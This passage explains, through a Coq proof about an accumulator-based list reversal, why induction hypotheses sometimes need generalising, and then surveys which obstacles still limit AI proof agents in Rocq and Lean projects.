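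```
Fixpoint rev_acc (l acc : list nat) :=
  match l with
  | [] => acc
  | x :: l' => rev_acc l' (x :: acc)
  end.
```

The function should agree with the library's `rev` when `acc` starts out empty:

```
rev_acc l [] = rev l
```

Induction on `l`, the obvious approach, gets stuck in the case of a list `x :: l`. The left side computes to `rev_acc l [x]`, but the induction hypothesis covers only `rev_acc l []`, so it doesn't apply. More computation or better tactics won't help, because the proof needs the hypothesis for a different value of `acc`.

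The solution is to state what the function does for every `acc`:

```
Lemma rev_acc_general : forall l acc,
  rev_acc l acc = rev l ++ acc.
Proof.
  induction l as [| x l IH]; intros acc.
  - reflexivity.
  - simpl. rewrite IH. rewrite <- app_assoc. reflexivity.
Qed.
```

`++` joins two lists. The new statement is stronger than the original but easier to prove, because it also gives a stronger induction hypothesis. `IH` now holds for every second list, including `x :: acc`, which the proof needs. `app_assoc` then moves the brackets in a chain of `++`. The original lemma follows by setting `acc` to the empty list.

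The proof requires the right side `rev l ++ acc`, which doesn't appear in the original lemma. Retrieval can't supply the general lemma unless someone has already stated it, and CoqHammer doesn't search for it. The model has to state the lemma itself, as QUARRY prompts it to.

Feedback makes the problem easier to notice, because the agent can see that the stuck goal has `[x]` where the hypothesis has `[]`. RAIN gives the model this kind of feedback, but Zhou and colleagues don't measure how often the model strengthens a hypothesis, and no other Rocq study appears to measure this either.

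Reports from larger projects are mixed. Claude Code left "for every continuation" out of its theorem about CertiCoq, which is the same mistake as holding `acc` fixed, and a human had to point it out. In the later work on the garbage collector and on new compiler passes in Lean, agents found the invariant or the argument themselves.

### Which obstacles remain

Lack of access to the project was the obstacle that affected the most lemmas. Agents have largely removed it because they can look up definitions, search for lemmas and read nearby proofs. The evidence is strongest for lemmas with short human proofs, where RAIN's attempts almost always succeed outside the four-colour project. But the search tools still mostly match names, so an agent can miss a lemma with an unexpected name.

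The ability to use a definition depends more on the model. The systems that Bayazıt and colleagues tested in 2025 failed on most Verdi theorems even with the right statements in their input. Models have since improved and agents have gained feedback, but no experiment separates the two effects on those theorems. RAIN's poor results with Qwen3.5-Flash suggest that access and feedback can't make up for a weak model.

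Models still produce long proofs less reliably and at greater expense than short ones. Repeated attempts have worked well in tests so far, but those tests contain few long proofs. RAIN failed on all five of the four-colour lemmas in each of ten attempts. Three of those lemmas have short human proofs, so neither length nor bad luck is enough to explain the failures.

The need to invent general statements and helper lemmas is the hardest obstacle to assess, because proof-regeneration tests usually leave the author's helper lemmas in the file. A test that deleted those lemmas along with the proof would directly measure how well agents invent such statements, and would better indicate how they would do on a project that nobody has yet divided into lemmas.
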